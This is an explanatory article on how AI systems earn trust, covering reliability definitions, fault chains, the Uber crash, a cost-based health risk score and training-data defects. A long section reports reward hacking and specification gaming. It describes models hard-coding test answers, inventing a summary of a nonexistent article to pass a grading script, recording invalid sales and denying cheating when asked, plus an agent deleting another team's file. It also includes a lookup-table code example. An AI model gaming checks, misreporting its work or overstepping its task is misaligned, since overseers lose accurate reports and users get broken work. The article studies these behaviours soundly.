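# Trustworthiness of AI systems from design through training to use

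## What trustworthiness and reliability mean for an AI system

An AI system is a computer system that produces predictions, recommendations, text or decisions, usually using a *model*, a mathematical function whose internal numbers a computer has fitted to data. Hospitals use AI systems to estimate patients' risk of disease, banks use them to score loan applications, and software firms use them to write code. An AI system is *trustworthy* if it deserves the reliance of those who act on its output and there is evidence that it does. It is *reliable* if it keeps delivering correct service over a stated period, under stated conditions.

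Both words were in use before they were applied to AI. Engineers of fault-tolerant computers set up a joint committee on terminology in 1980, and Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004) presented the definitions that grew out of its work in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*. They meant these definitions to cover anything from a single logic gate to a network with human operators, and most of them apply easily to AI.

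### Dependability and trust

The paper's umbrella term is *dependability*, which it defines twice. The original definition is "the ability to deliver service that can justifiably be trusted". A system that happens to work does not meet this definition if nobody has evidence that justifies trusting it. Nearly every system fails sometimes, and this definition gives no way to tell when a system has failed too much. The paper therefore adds the criterion that a dependable system avoids failures that are more frequent or more severe than is acceptable. It prints this criterion once with "and" and once with "or", but "or" must be right, since a system that fails once a decade and kills everyone aboard would otherwise pass. To apply the criterion, someone has to specify what is acceptable for a particular use.

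The same paper defines trust as "accepted dependence", which people may accept without thinking or because they have no alternative. A loan officer ordered to follow a computer's score trusts it in this sense even if she thinks it is worthless. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025) finds that philosophers and psychologists at least agree that trust is a person's attitude, trustworthiness is a property of the thing, and both depend on the task.

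People's trust in an AI system can differ from how trustworthy the system is. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) considers trust warranted only if it is caused by the system's ability to keep a specified "contract", so that tampering with this ability would change the trust. Trust that rests on a polished interface fails this test because it would remain after the tampering. For the same reason, a survey of users is a poor measure of a system's trustworthiness. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) warns that people may misjudge how trustworthy a system is.

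Some philosophers object that machines are the wrong kind of thing to trust. *Limits of trust in medical AI* (2025) cites Annette Baier, who defines trust as reliance on another's good will, and Russell Hardin, who holds that it requires believing that the trusted person's interests include one's own. *Honesty and Its Limits* (2026) likewise treats trust as more than reliance, and advises developers who regard their system as a tool to talk about its reliability. This is a fair point about the word "trust", but engineers still need to know whether a system deserves reliance. A model that reads X-rays has no good will towards anyone, yet a radiologist can have good reason to rely on it or to avoid doing so.

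### Reliability and its neighbours

Engineers distinguish several properties that people conflate in everyday speech. The definitions below follow Avižienis and colleagues, except that of accuracy, which follows ordinary statistical use.

| Property | Meaning | How a loan-scoring service could lack it |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Continuity of correct service | Scores are right for weeks, then wrong at every month-end |
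| Availability | Readiness for correct service | The service is down when the branches open |
| Safety | Absence of catastrophic consequences for users and surroundings | Scores steer families into debts that cost them their homes |
| Security | Confidentiality, integrity and availability, against unauthorised acts | An intruder reads applicants' records or alters their scores |
| Accuracy | Share of answers that are right on a given set of cases | Too many scores are wrong in a test on past loans |

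*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) argues that AI developers have blurred the meaning of safety, often equating it with a system doing what its makers intend. Safety engineers instead start from the harm a system could do even while it meets its specification. In Khlaaf's example, a self-driving car has the functional requirement "Move into the correct lane before a turn". The matching safety requirement is that the car must not cross a lane boundary if this would make another driver, travelling at a legal speed, brake, accelerate or swerve at more than two metres per second squared. A car could meet the functional requirement on every trip and still violate the safety requirement.

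Reliability is the probability that an AI system will perform correctly, without unacceptable side effects, over repeated use. Accuracy is a tempting substitute because it is easy to measure, but *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) argues that average accuracy on a test set measures capability rather than this probability.

### Faults, errors and failures

A *failure* occurs when the service a system delivers departs from what the system is for. An *error* is a wrong state inside the system that may lead to a failure. A *fault* is the cause of an error. Suppose a programmer types the wrong tax rate for one region into an invoicing program. The wrong rate is a fault, and it stays *dormant* until the program handles a customer from that region. The program then holds a wrong total in memory, which is an error. The failure occurs when the invoice goes out with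 that total.

The chain can break. The program may overwrite the wrong total before using it, or a second check may catch it. The chain can also continue, because the failure of one component is a fault for whatever depends on it: the wrong invoice becomes a wrong entry in the customer's accounts. (Usage varies. Khlaaf follows an international standard in which an "error" can be the human slip itself and a "fault" is how it shows up in the software, so the order partly reverses.)

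Avižienis and colleagues describe two ways a service can fail. It may break its specification, as the invoicing program did, or it may follow a specification that misdescribes the function. Suppose a bank makes five-year loans but asks for a model that predicts default in the first twelve months. Even a perfect model of first-year default would let through people who stop paying in year three. That counts as a failure because the model is judged by what the bank needs rather than the specification it wrote. Avižienis and colleagues acknowledge a drawback of this definition, which is that failures can be "subjective and disputable" and people may recognise one only by its consequences. For AI the drawback is worth accepting, since so much of a learned system's specification consists of examples and numerical targets that stand in for what people want.

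Failures also differ in how visible they are. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026) collected 13,602 documented faults from 40 agentic systems, in which a model takes a series of actions through software tools. Many of the faults did not cause clearly visible failures, and weak error handling and sparse logs hid their causes. A collection of faults cannot show how often such systems fail, but it does show that the absence of a reported error is weak evidence that a system is working correctly.

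### How people build a learned model

In machine learning, people supply examples and a measure of success, and an algorithm finds the rule that the computer follows, whereas in ordinary software a programmer writes that rule. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019) divides the work into four stages: data management, model learning, model verification and model deployment.

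*Data management* means collecting examples, cleaning them and often labelling them with the right answer. For a loan model, each past loan $i$ has application details $x_i$ and an outcome $y_i$, which is 1 if the borrower defaulted and 0 otherwise. The team sets some loans aside for testing.

*Model learning* fits the model $f$ to the rest. The model has adjustable numbers, its parameters $\theta$, and turns an application into an estimated chance of default. A *loss function* $\ell$ assigns each estimate a penalty, small if it is close to the outcome and large if it is far off. Training searches for the parameters with the lowest average penalty over the $n$ training loans:

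$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

That line reflects the bank's purpose only through the choice of loans, the recorded outcomes, the form of the model and the penalty. This is why Ashmore and colleagues say that the data "encode the requirements".

Other kinds of training use a different signal but follow the same principle. In *reinforcement learning*, the model acts in an environment and receives positive or negative rewards, and the algorithm adjusts the parameters by trial and error. Developers of language models first train them on large bodies of text and then refine them in *post-training*. Gains in ability increasingly come from this second stage, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news story on an international scientific assessment.

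*Model verification* tests the trained model on the held-out examples, which it was not fitted to. If it does badly, the team goes back to the data or the training. *Model deployment* puts the model into a larger system, where people monitor and update it.

These four stages begin with data. Ashmore and colleagues treat requirements as an input from outside, but one possible mistake they list is a loss function that fails to capture the original intent. Someone has to look for that mistake, so *specification* needs its own stage at the start. A later scheme, which *E-LENS* (2025) describes, puts "requirements elicitation" before the other four.

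### What this does to ordinary software assurance

Aviation has a very strict form of software assurance. The standard DO-178 demands a traceable path from defined requirements to the finished program, so an engineer can point to a requirement and then to the code that satisfies it. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) reports no recorded commercial crashes attributed to a failure of software certified under the standard. This record does not rule out crashes caused by bad requirements, which come down from the design of the wider aircraft system. Code that faithfully carries out a bad requirement could still pass.

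A trained model has no such code to point to. Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026) observe in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* that developers often rely on held-out data alone, and that test results cannot easily distinguish a model that has learned a general mechanism from one that has learned a coincidental pattern in the data. Such patterns are usually discovered only after the model starts making mistakes, as Ratti and Zuchowski (2026) note of image classifiers in *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?*.

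The usual measure of thorough software testing, *coverage*, also fails for neural networks. Coverage is the share of a program's statements or branches that its tests have run. A neural network's code does much the same arithmetic whatever the network has learned, so tests can run all of it and reveal almost nothing about how the network behaves. Ashmore and colleagues make this point about the code for a single artificial neuron.

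EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, wrote in its 2024 concept paper on machine learning that existing assurance methods do not fit the shift "from programming to learning". It proposed *learning assurance*, which is planned work to show, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process and that the model works on new inputs. Some of the means of showing this did not yet exist for the most critical functions, so the agency said it would at first accept machine-learning components only below the two highest levels of criticality. EASA has since proposed detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness. There may be no single replacement for the existing assurance methods. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) cites a review in which mathematical proof, monitoring during operation and limits built into the system's design each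 met only part of what certification requires.

### What a reliability claim needs

No one can test the claim "This language model is reliable" as it stands. According to Pan and colleagues, it lacks a definition of failure, an operating envelope, and evidence.

The definition of failure has to cover how the system works as well as what it produces. An agent that completes its task with a password it had no permission to use has failed. The *operating envelope* states the users, inputs, tools and conditions to which the claim applies. Khlaaf also calls for an envelope, on safety grounds, and argues that without one a general-purpose model has too many risks to assess. The evidence comes from tests before release and monitoring afterwards. It supports the claim only for the exact *configuration* in use, the combination of model, prompt, settings, tools and serving software, and only while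 conditions stay materially the same.

Pan and colleagues' study of self-driving cars on test in California illustrates the scheme. The envelope is the state's public roads from December 2017 to November 2019, and the study covers four companies. A failure is a disengagement, in which the car leaves autonomous mode. The evidence is the 479 disengagements in the companies' mandatory reports, together with the miles driven. Waymo had the most disengagements, 224, but the lowest rate, 0.083 per thousand miles. Zoox had 58, at a rate about seven times as high. Ranking the companies by number of disengagements alone would therefore have put Waymo last. The definition of failure also limits the result, because it leaves out dangerous driving when nobody takes over.

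### One fault from entry to failure

In a hypothetical case, a bank wants to refuse personal loans to anyone with more than a 5 percent chance of default. In its past records, nearly everyone who left the "months in current job" field blank was a pensioner. A conversion script stored these blanks as zeros, introducing a fault during data management. Only 2 in 100 of those pensioners defaulted, so training produces parameters that link zero months in a job to a low risk of default.

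The held-out loans come from the same database and carry the same false zeros, so the rule predicts their outcomes well and verification misses the fault. After release, the fault lies dormant because the bank's website turns away employed applicants with less than six months in their job before their details reach the model. The only zeros that reach the model still belong to pensioners, whose scores are about right.

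Eighteen months later, the marketing department drops the website rule to attract younger customers. Someone who started work on Monday applies, with a true zero for time in the job. That input activates the fault, and the model computes a 2 percent chance of default for a person whose real chance is nearer 14 percent. The wrong number is the error. A loan officer who asked about the new job could stop the error from causing a failure, but this bank has no such check. The offer goes out, and the service has failed because the bank needed a refusal.

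If 600 new starters borrow on these terms, the model's estimates imply about 12 defaults, but the bank gets about 84. The program never crashes and every score arrives on time. The test result on file is still valid, but only for applicants who had passed the website rule. Marketing changed the operating envelope, and nobody retested the model. The first sign of trouble is a rise in missed payments, months after the bank has lent the money.

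## Specifications that miss the intended function

The false zeros in the bank's records were a fault in the data. Faults can also enter earlier, when people write down what a system is for. For example, the bank with five-year loans asked for a model that predicted default in the first year.

A specification has a *missing requirement* when it leaves out a situation that the system will meet. A *wrong proxy* is a measurable quantity that the team uses in place of the one that matters, but that differs from it in cases people care about. An *exploitable reward* is a score that the system can raise through actions nobody wanted. Wrong proxies and exploitable rewards overlap, since every reward is a proxy, but with an exploitable reward, the system's own actions make the score a worse measure of what the team wanted. A wrong proxy can be inaccurate before anyone builds a model, as when a patient's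 medical bills misrepresent how ill she is.

### A missing requirement: the Uber crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with an experimental driving system was travelling through Tempe, Arizona, at about 44 mph. A woman was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The car hit her at 39 mph and killed her. The driving system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

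The sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. The software sorted every object into one of four classes (vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other") and used the class to predict its path. It predicted that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane, and it treated an "other" object as stationary. It assigned pedestrians a destination only if they were near a crosswalk, although it could project a crossing from the speed of someone it had continuously classed as a pedestrian. It never classed this woman as a pedestrian because, according to the board, she was crossing where there was no crosswalk and the design made no allowance for jaywalkers.

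A second design choice made this worse. Each time the software changed an object's class, it discarded the record of the object's earlier movement.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between standing still and along the next lane |
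| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software detected an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared and allowed it to increase by at most 5 metres per second squared each second. It had also programmed a one-second pause before any emergency braking, because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake hard unnecessarily. When the pause ended, braking within these limits could no longer prevent a collision. The software then sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a collision less severe.

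Within those limits, a car needs about 42 metres to stop from 44.8 mph. The Volvo was 74 metres from the point of impact 3.9 seconds before the crash, and just over 20 metres away at 1.2 seconds. A correct prediction at 3.9 seconds would have left plenty of room to stop.

The NTSB named a different probable cause: the human operator, who was supposed to watch the road and stop the error from becoming a failure, was looking at her phone. But the board listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment as a contributing factor, and found that the company had not adequately managed a risk it could anticipate. The missing requirement had stayed dormant while Uber's test cars drove that route about 50,000 times, and the company's records show no earlier crash in which one of them hit a pedestrian.

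### A wrong proxy: cost in place of illness

Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex conditions dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so the health systems use commercial risk scores to choose patients. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used score at a large academic hospital, using records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. The hospital automatically identified patients who scored above the 97th percentile for its programme and asked family doctors to consider those above the 55th.

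The score was meant to identify patients with the greatest health needs, but the algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost. Among patients at the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8.

Such a score could look accurate because sick people usually cost more than healthy people, so a prediction of cost picks out many of the right patients. A developer who checks the predictions against the following year's bills is only testing how well the model predicts cost. Suppose one patient has four chronic conditions and another has five, but each costs $10,000 because the second finds it harder to get appointments. A model that predicts $10,000 for both is exactly right about cost, but it gives the sicker patient no priority over the other.

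On average, Black patients at the hospital had 58 percent more active chronic illnesses than White patients (1.90 against 1.20), but their care cost only 12 percent more ($8,442 against $7,540). They made fewer outpatient visits and nearly twice as many emergency visits. Obermeyer and colleagues attribute the bias to unequal access to care, so less money is spent on Black patients than on equally sick White patients.

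Their test for bias compares patients who have the same score $R$ and asks whether an outcome $Y$ is the same on average for both groups:

$$E[Y \mid R, \text{Black}] = E[Y \mid R, \text{White}]$$

The result depends on the tester's choice of $Y$. The equation can hold when $Y$ is cost but fail badly when $Y$ is illness. The researchers could test it for illness because they had diagnoses and laboratory results as well as bills.

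They calculated that removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. Black patients were about 12 percent of the sample. Correcting one choice of target, made before training began, would therefore have a large effect.

Predicting illness instead of cost still relies on a proxy. The programme is supposed to help the patients who will benefit most, and Obermeyer and colleagues note that health systems assume these are the patients with the greatest needs. But a patient with five conditions that no nurse can improve may gain less than one with two that are badly managed.

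### An exploitable reward: passing the tests without doing the task

Let $U(a)$ be how well an output $a$ serves the intended function, and let $R(a)$ be the score that the specification gives it. Training pushes a model towards outputs with a high score:

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_{a} R(a)$$

*Reward hacking*, or *specification gaming*, happens when a system achieves a high $R$ but a low $U$ in a way its developers or users did not intend. Some researchers use "reward hacking" only for cases that occur during training.

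Suppose a shop wants a function that adds up an order and takes 10 percent off any total above $100. Three tests check it: items at $20 and $30 should come to $50, two items at $60 should come to $108, and one item at $40 should come to $40. Here are two programs that pass:

```python
def total_a(prices):
    s = sum(prices)
    return s * 0.9 if s > 100 else s

def total_b(prices):
    answers = {(20, 30): 50, (60, 60): 108, (40,): 40}
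    return answers.get(tuple(prices), 0)
```

The first program prices every order correctly. The second looks up the expected answers to the three tests and charges nothing for every other order. If $R$ is the share of tests passed and $U$ is the share of real orders priced correctly, both programs have $R = 1$, while $U$ is 1 for the first and close to 0 for the second.

Suppose someone mistyped 40 as 44 when writing the third test, an error of a kind that real test suites sometimes contain. The correct program now passes only two of the three tests, while a lookup table with 44 typed into it still passes all three. The lookup table therefore earns the higher reward, even though using it would bankrupt the shop.

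### How often models exploit their specifications

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) presents eight settings for measuring this behavior. Developers use reinforcement learning to train reasoning models to work through a problem in text before answering. Two settings are coding problems in which one test expects a wrong answer, so a model can pass every test only by gaming them. In another, a customer-service agent has to share a rating link after each conversation, and gaming means withholding the link more often from rude customers. An email assistant can hide a message that recommends a rival assistant. A sales agent can reach its quota by recording invalid sales. Two multiple-choice settings offer a high score for a wrong or undesirable answer.

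The data-entry setting resembles the shop example most closely. The model has to summarise three articles, but one file is empty. A script gives full marks if there are three entries, each with the right file name and between 200 and 500 characters long. In one run, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the empty file, read the script, and invented a summary of an article that did not exist.

Every frontier model in the study gamed at least sometimes in most of the settings. Grok 4 did so most, and the two Claude models least. The study also compared four pairs of openly available models. In each pair, developers had made the second model by giving the first further training that included reinforcement learning for reasoning. The second model gamed more often in every pair, with relative increases of 32 to 170 percent. A 170 percent increase would raise a rate of 10 percent to 27 percent. The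 average increase was 301 percent in the coding settings and 43 percent elsewhere, which is consistent with these models' heavy training on mathematics and code. The researchers could not tell whether the models had learned particular exploits in training or a general style of reasoning that leads to them.

More reasoning at the time of use also raised the rate for every model tested, though the error bars overlapped in three of six cases.

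Those models are now old. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026, covers 20 models, most of them newer. It reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) adds rates of 4.1 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9 percent for Grok 4.7 and 62.8 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Faisal also mentions Anthropic research in which models that learned to cheat in training later misbehaved more seriously.

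Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1 percent, but its confidence interval runs from 1.2 to 7.8, so small differences in that ranking mean little. The gap between 4 percent and 50 percent is meaningful, and it shows that a capable agent need not have a high rate.

Gray Swan also counts more kinds of behaviour than the May study. In one of its scenarios, an agent asked to free space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using. The agent met the stated goal without cheating a test script, but it did damage the request had not mentioned. The case could equally count as a missing requirement.

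An agent's surroundings can also change how often it cheats. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. When Vaid told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 percent cheated in the first round. Among agents that had seen a teammate cheat and have the work accepted, 94 percent cheated. A rate measured on agents working alone may therefore greatly underestimate how often the same model cheats in a team.

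### How far to trust these rates

In a more cautious review from October 2026, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) rated 19 studies of worrying AI behaviours on whether they measure what they are meant to measure, whether they cover the whole of that behaviour, and whether their results would hold outside the experiment. They judged reward hacking "weakly plausible" based on two studies. Base rates in those studies were low, and neither had confirmed that the behaviour arises under natural conditions. None of the 19 studies scored well on whether its results would hold outside the experiment.

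The label describes the quality of the evidence, not a probability estimate. The review also considers only systems available up to mid-2025, so its verdict does not cover the models on Gray Swan's list. Its questions are still worth asking about the newer work.

In the sales setting of the May study, the agent's instructions make reaching the quota its "top priority" and include only a request to "avoid" discounts above 10 percent. An agent that records a sale at a 21 percent discount may have been following that order of priority. When Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues replaced the soft wording with flat prohibitions, the rate of such sales fell to nearly zero. Much of the behavior measured in the sales setting therefore seems to result from a missing requirement. In the coding settings, an explicit instruction not to hard-code test cases made less difference, so those results are better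 evidence that models exploit a reward despite a clear instruction.

Cheating is also hard to detect, so measured rates can be too low. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) warns that both human inspectors and AI judges can be unreliable, and plants known exploits in tasks so that software can automatically detect when an agent uses one. NIST, the US standards institute, had people confirm each case of cheating it reported in past evaluations, but says its tool may have missed others. Asking the model whether it cheated is also unreliable. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute caught all five frontier models it tested cheating on cybersecurity tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked.

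Evidence from everyday use is rough. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about AI agents, of which an automatic classifier labelled 217 as reward hacking. Nobody has verified the complaints or knows how many uneventful sessions went unreported, so they can't be used to estimate how often reward hacking occurs.

Reward hacking now seems to occur beyond a few contrived experiments. How often a given model will do it in a given company's work is still unknown, and a figure from a public ranking cannot establish this.

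### Would a complete specification solve the problem?

Each of these failures came from a difference between the specification and the intended function. A complete specification would prevent such failures almost by definition, because it would match the intended function everywhere.

A practical fix for the shop's function is to specify the result for every possible order in one sentence: return the sum, less 10 percent if the sum is above $100. An engineer could prove that the first program meets this specification for all inputs, while the lookup table would fail immediately.

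Driving is harder to specify. The requirement "never hit a person" covers every pedestrian, but software cannot act on it directly. Engineers have to translate it into object classes, predicted paths and braking limits, and Uber's omission occurred in that step. Requirements also conflict. A car that brakes hard for anything that might enter its lane will do so unnecessarily many times a day, which is why Uber added the one-second pause. Even with more requirements, someone has to decide how many false alarms to accept to prevent a collision.

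The hospital faces a different obstacle. "Enrol the patients who will benefit most" states its goal well, but no database records that benefit, because nobody can observe how the same person would fare both with and without the programme. A randomised trial can estimate the average benefit for groups of patients, which would be a better target than cost but still a proxy for the benefit to an individual.

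Reward hacking raises another objection, that a model may violate a requirement even when it is written down. Some models in the May study still gamed the coding tests when the prompt prohibited hard-coded answers. The researchers also knew in advance which exploit to forbid, an advantage that people writing real prompts lack.

Precise specifications still help. In the data-entry setting, a sentence telling the model to skip any impossible task cut the rate of invented summaries to below 3 percent for every model except Grok, whose rate fell to 7 percent. That sentence was easy to write, but it is hard to know which sentence a specification is missing.

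### Looking for the gaps before release

Safety engineers have two established ways of searching. *Hazard analysis* works backwards from harm. The team lists the harms the system could do, then the *hazards*, or system states that could lead to each harm, and then the possible causes of each hazard. It then writes requirements that prevent the hazard or limit the damage.

For the Uber car, one harm is the death of a pedestrian. The hazard is that the car is heading for a person and is not braking. To list the causes, the team has to ask where on this road a person might be. A person could be anywhere on it, so the specification has to require the car to predict crossings away from crosswalks.

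*Failure mode and effects analysis*, or FMEA, works in the opposite direction. The team lists the parts of the system and what each part is for, and asks how each could fail and what would follow. In a common version, the team scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, for how often it is likely to occur, and for how hard it is to detect in time. It multiplies the three scores into a *risk priority number*. Here is one row for a car like Uber's, with invented scores:

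| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Part and function | Path predictor: forecasts where each detected object will go |
| Failure mode | Forecasts that a moving person will stand still |
| Cause | A change of class erases the record of earlier movement |
| Effect | No braking until the person is in the car's lane; possible death |
| Existing control | Human operator watches the road |
| Severity, occurrence, detection | 10, 4, 8 |
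| Risk priority number | 10 × 4 × 8 = 320 |
| Action | Keep the record when the class changes; test with people pushing bicycles across the road |

Uber made the first of these changes after the crash. Multiplying the scores can give a rare disaster a low priority number. A fatal failure with scores of 10, 2 and 2 gets 40, while a moderate nuisance with scores of 4, 4 and 4 gets 64. A sensible team reviews every row with a high severity score, whatever its priority number.

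The two methods find different faults.

| Fault | Hazard analysis | FMEA |
|---|---|---|
| Missing requirement | Well suited, because it starts from the harm and not from the specification | Finds it only if it appears as a malfunction of a listed part |
| Wrong proxy | Finds it if the team counts an overlooked patient as a harm | Finds it if the team lists the training label as a part whose function is to represent illness |
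| Exploitable reward | Identifies outcomes to prevent, but seldom the particular exploit | Finds that a test script can pass bad work, but seldom every way of fooling it |

The result of an FMEA can depend on how the team describes a part's function. If the hospital's team writes that the label's function is "to record cost", they will find no failure, because the label records cost correctly. To find exploitable rewards, the team also needs to let capable models attempt the task and then read what they did, since a model may find exploits that no engineer thought of.

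Neither method can list a cause that nobody imagines, but a hazard analysis can call for protection that works whatever the cause. The Volvo came with its own automatic emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Both companies considered the two systems incompatible, partly because their radars used the same frequencies. After the crash, Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, assuming perfect sensors. The factory system avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

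## Defects in training data

A team can write a good specification and still train a bad model, because a model learns mostly from its examples. Data are *fit* for a task if a model can learn from them what the task requires. Fitness therefore depends on the task. Ashmore and colleagues point out that a collection of German road signs does not suit a car meant for British roads. They want data to be relevant to the intended use, complete enough to cover the situations the system will meet, balanced across types of cases, and accurate.

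People who rely on a model need evidence that its training data are sound. *From Data Quality to Data Trustworthiness in AI-Driven Software-Intensive Embedded Systems* (Gopinath, Bosch and Olsson, 2026), a review of 27 studies, defines data trustworthiness as the extent to which "verifiable evidence justifies relying on data" for a specified task. Data can fall short because labels are wrong, cases are missing or rare, nobody knows where the data came from, or someone has tampered with them.

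### Wrong labels

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, searched ten widely used test sets of images, text and audio for wrong labels. Software flagged examples whose labels conflicted with a trained model's predictions, and five online workers judged each flagged example sent to them. On average, at least 3.3 percent of labels were wrong. In ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, about 6 percent were wrong.

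Experts then checked a sample of ImageNet pictures that the software had not flagged and found fault with 16 percent of the labels, which would bring the total share of faulty labels to nearly 20 percent. But in more than half of those cases, both the given label and an alternative fitted the picture. These are test labels, but the same procedures often produce training labels.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 test labels are wrong. A perfect model would score 95 percent because its answers would differ from those 50 labels, while a model that copied the labellers' mistakes would score 100 percent with only 950 correct answers. Any model that scores above 95 percent must have reproduced some of the mistakes. A model that scores 97 percent, for example, has matched at least 20 wrong labels.

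A model can learn to copy labelling mistakes only if they follow a pattern. It can't predict random mistakes from the pictures, but if labellers regularly call coyotes dogs, it will learn to do the same. Northcutt and colleagues found that most of the errors were systematic. Correcting them hardly changed the overall ranking of 34 ImageNet models. On the mislabelled pictures alone, however, the corrections moved the large model NASNet from first place to 29th and the small ResNet-18 from last to first. Part of that reversal is automatic, since a model that matches the old label must miss the corrected one.

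A newer audit, *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2026), found that missing labels are a bigger problem than wrong ones in object detection, where a model has to find each object in a picture and draw a box around it. The researchers relabelled four well-known image collections, with at least 11 people judging the class of each object. At most 2.6 percent of the original objects had the wrong class, but the number of labelled objects rose by 40 percent in COCO, a set of everyday photographs, and by 60 percent in KITTI, a set of street scenes for research on driving. Many of the new objects were small, partly hidden or crowded together. KITTI's makers had also deliberately left some regions unlabelled, so not all of its missing labels were mistakes.

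On KITTI, the new labels reversed the ranking of two detectors. RT-DETR, which was trained on the original KITTI labels, scored 78.5 out of 100 against those labels and 27.3 against the new ones. Grounding DINO, a general detector that finds objects from a text description, rose from 29.2 to 39.4. RT-DETR had probably learned to skip the kinds of object that the original labellers skipped. Penquitt and colleagues call model rankings "largely stable", which is fair for COCO but not for KITTI.

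A *label audit* rechecks a sample of labels, usually ones that software has flagged as suspicious. The best method in the same study found about half of the label errors in COCO, and 38 percent of its flags were correct. It was also the simplest method. It lists every box that a detector draws where no label matches, starting with those the detector is most confident about. Three purpose-built methods did worse, although such methods had performed well in earlier tests on artificial errors.

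Audits of this kind are also circular. For *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems*, Gopinath, Bosch and Olsson (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners in nine organisations, more than half of them working on automotive or other safety-critical AI. One engineer's team trains a model on its labels, runs it over all the data and rechecks the sequences where prediction and label differ most. This finds many isolated mistakes, but if the labellers always make the same mistake, the model learns it too, and its predictions match the wrong labels. To find such mistakes, the team needs some labels from people who work independently of the original labellers.

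### Missing and rare cases

Data with perfect labels can still contain too few examples of a situation that matters, and an average score can hide the result. Suppose a model is right for 97 percent of most patients, but for only 40 percent of a group that makes up one patient in twenty. Its overall accuracy is

$$0.95 \times 0.97 + 0.05 \times 0.40 \approx 0.94$$

and a hospital that sees only the 94 percent has no reason to worry.

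Penquitt and colleagues measured a gap of this kind on COCO. They scored detectors out of 100 on how well they found objects and how closely their stated probabilities matched the spread of human judgements. YOLOv8-L and OWL-ViT both scored 67.8 on large objects, but on small objects they scored 30.3 and 14 respectively. Grounding DINO, the best detector overall with 55.1, scored 78.8 on large objects and 38.4 on small ones. Small objects are harder to detect whatever the training data, so the gap does not prove that the data were at fault. Anyone choosing a detector for a car still needs the separate scores, because a distant pedestrian is a small object.

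A *subgroup test* reports such scores for each group. Someone must first think of the group and be able to identify its members in the data. Any fault in the labels, such as the hospital score's use of cost in place of illness, also affects the results. The test does not cover cases that never reached the database.

Training data can lack some cases because of how people collect it. A product owner in the interviews described a collection of 10,000 car crashes recorded by hardware inside the vehicles. The most violent crashes destroy the hardware, so the collection lacked the most serious tenth of crashes, which by the product owner's estimate included 95 percent of the fatal accidents. Recording another 10,000 crashes in the same way would leave the same gap.

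A *coverage check* compares the data with a list of situations in the operating envelope to find such gaps. Ashmore and colleagues recommend that the list also include failures elsewhere in the system. For example, a driving model may receive pictures through a cracked camera lens, which is a failure, as well as through a lens with a fly on it, which is part of ordinary driving. The number of combinations soon becomes unmanageable. Ten factors, such as weather, time of day and type of road, give more than a million combinations if each has four values. The team therefore has to choose which combinations to check, and it will overlook any factor that is not on the list. Ashmore and colleagues consider measuring completeness an unsolved problem.

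Teams sometimes fill gaps with *synthetic data*, which a simulator or another model generates. One practitioner in the interviews used artificial scenarios for events too rare to record, and another trusted simulated outdoor distances more than measured ones because the real measurements were unreliable. A third warned that new examples generated by a model from a few real ones cluster around the originals, so the data set gets bigger without covering the borderline cases between classes.

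### Unknown origin and training on model output

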